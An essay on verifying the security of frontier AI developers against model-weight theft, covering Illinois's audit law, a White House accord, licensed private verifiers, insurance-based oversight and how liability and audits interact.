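Self-assessment has a discouraging record. The US Department of Defense used to let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, auditors examined a sample and found contractors without multifactor login and with poor protection for sensitive information. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work. Health regulators also found widespread failures when they began auditing companies that had assessed themselves. Outside checks can fail too, as researchers found when some of the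 scanning tools used to certify shops under the payment card standard missed known weaknesses and let insecure companies pass.

#### Illinois and the White House accord

From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors must have technical expertise, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that they will see the unredacted versions of what developers publish. This is an improvement for security because the redacted parts matter most there.

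A developer that describes weak defences and maintains them could pass the audit, because the auditor has to decide only whether the developer has "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The public will see a high-level summary within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Readers of a summary that reports compliance won't learn whether the defences could stop a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

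Federal audits may come sooner. Under a White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the auditors have to check. The accord could do more than the Illinois law if those standards set a required level of protection for model weights. But the accord is voluntary, so a developer that fails an audit may face few consequences beyond embarrassment.

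#### Should developers choose their own verifiers?

Several recent proposals would leave much of the checking to private companies called independent verification organisations. The government would set safety goals and license the verifiers, and each developer would choose one. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball have developed versions of this idea. Supporters say verifiers would know the technology better than officials and update their standards faster, which would answer the complaint about outdated rules. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help a developer in court without giving it full immunity.

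In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that private verifiers would compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could go elsewhere if they disliked the rating. Supporters reply that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. Weil answers that a government able to judge verifiers that well would need them less.

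I don't think that settles it, because rechecking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than auditing everyone. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and other economists published in 2013, suggests that rechecking can help. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

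Illinois has done only part of this. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and that the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to win next year's contract. A state official could instead assign auditors from a licensed list at a fixed fee. The list might be short, because few people know how to test defences against an intelligence service, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to.

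Weil would have insurers judge developers' safety. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would lose money. He points out that fire insurers backed Underwriters' Laboratories in its early decades because they paid when buildings burned. Customer pressure now keeps product testing reliable, because the people hurt by a faulty appliance are usually the ones who bought it, but most people harmed by a frontier model would not be its customers.

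This argument is good for accidents that produce claims but much weaker for theft by a state, because an insurer loses nothing when nobody notices the theft. Weil accepts that for extreme catastrophes an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, since it couldn't cover the losses. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. He also expects measures that reduce insurable losses, including protection against model theft, to reduce catastrophic risks. That is probably true of basic security, but the most expensive defences prevent few losses that an insurer would pay for.

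### Where the routes help each other

A written security standard would make liability, insurance and disclosure work better. A court could use it to decide what reasonable care meant, which would leave the experts on each side less to argue about. An insurer could use an audit against that standard to set its premium. A developer could publish the security level an assessor had confirmed, and readers could compare it with the levels of rival developers.

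Liability could in turn make up for some weaknesses of a standard. If officials set the standard at SL3 and took years to raise it, liability would still give a developer a reason to do more if it could do so cheaply, provided that meeting the standard didn't give it immunity. Insurance could ensure that victims were paid when a theft led to a traceable disaster, which no inspection can do. Incident reports would show regulators and insurers which defences had failed.

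Some of the routes work against each other. A developer that faces large claims has a reason not to find or report a theft. Congress could stop victims from using theft reports in court, as Representative Moran's draft would, but that would weaken liability somewhat. A compromise would protect the report but not the access logs behind it, and would require developers to keep those logs.

Immunity for developers that meet a standard has a similar drawback, because they gain little from exceeding it. A government backstop can also weaken the incentive to prevent theft, although requiring a good security grade to qualify would give developers a reason to earn one. Insurance conflicts with efforts to attribute thefts, because a developer may lose its cover if evidence shows that a government was responsible. Lawmakers could avoid that by requiring insurers to cover such thefts up to a fixed amount.

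It would be risky for the regulator, the insurer and the courts to all rely on the same audit. If that audit missed a serious weakness 30% of the time, all three would miss it 30% of the time. Adding a separate government test with the same miss rate would reduce this to about 9%, if the audit and the test erred independently. A second audit that used the same checklist would help much less.

Each extra check also creates another document describing how to break in. In Illinois, a developer must keep unredacted audit reports for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper (2026). Auditors have to follow the developer's security rules, but insurers, regulators and government testers might hold their own copies. A foreign intelligence service that couldn't get into the developer's network could try to break into one of their networks instead.
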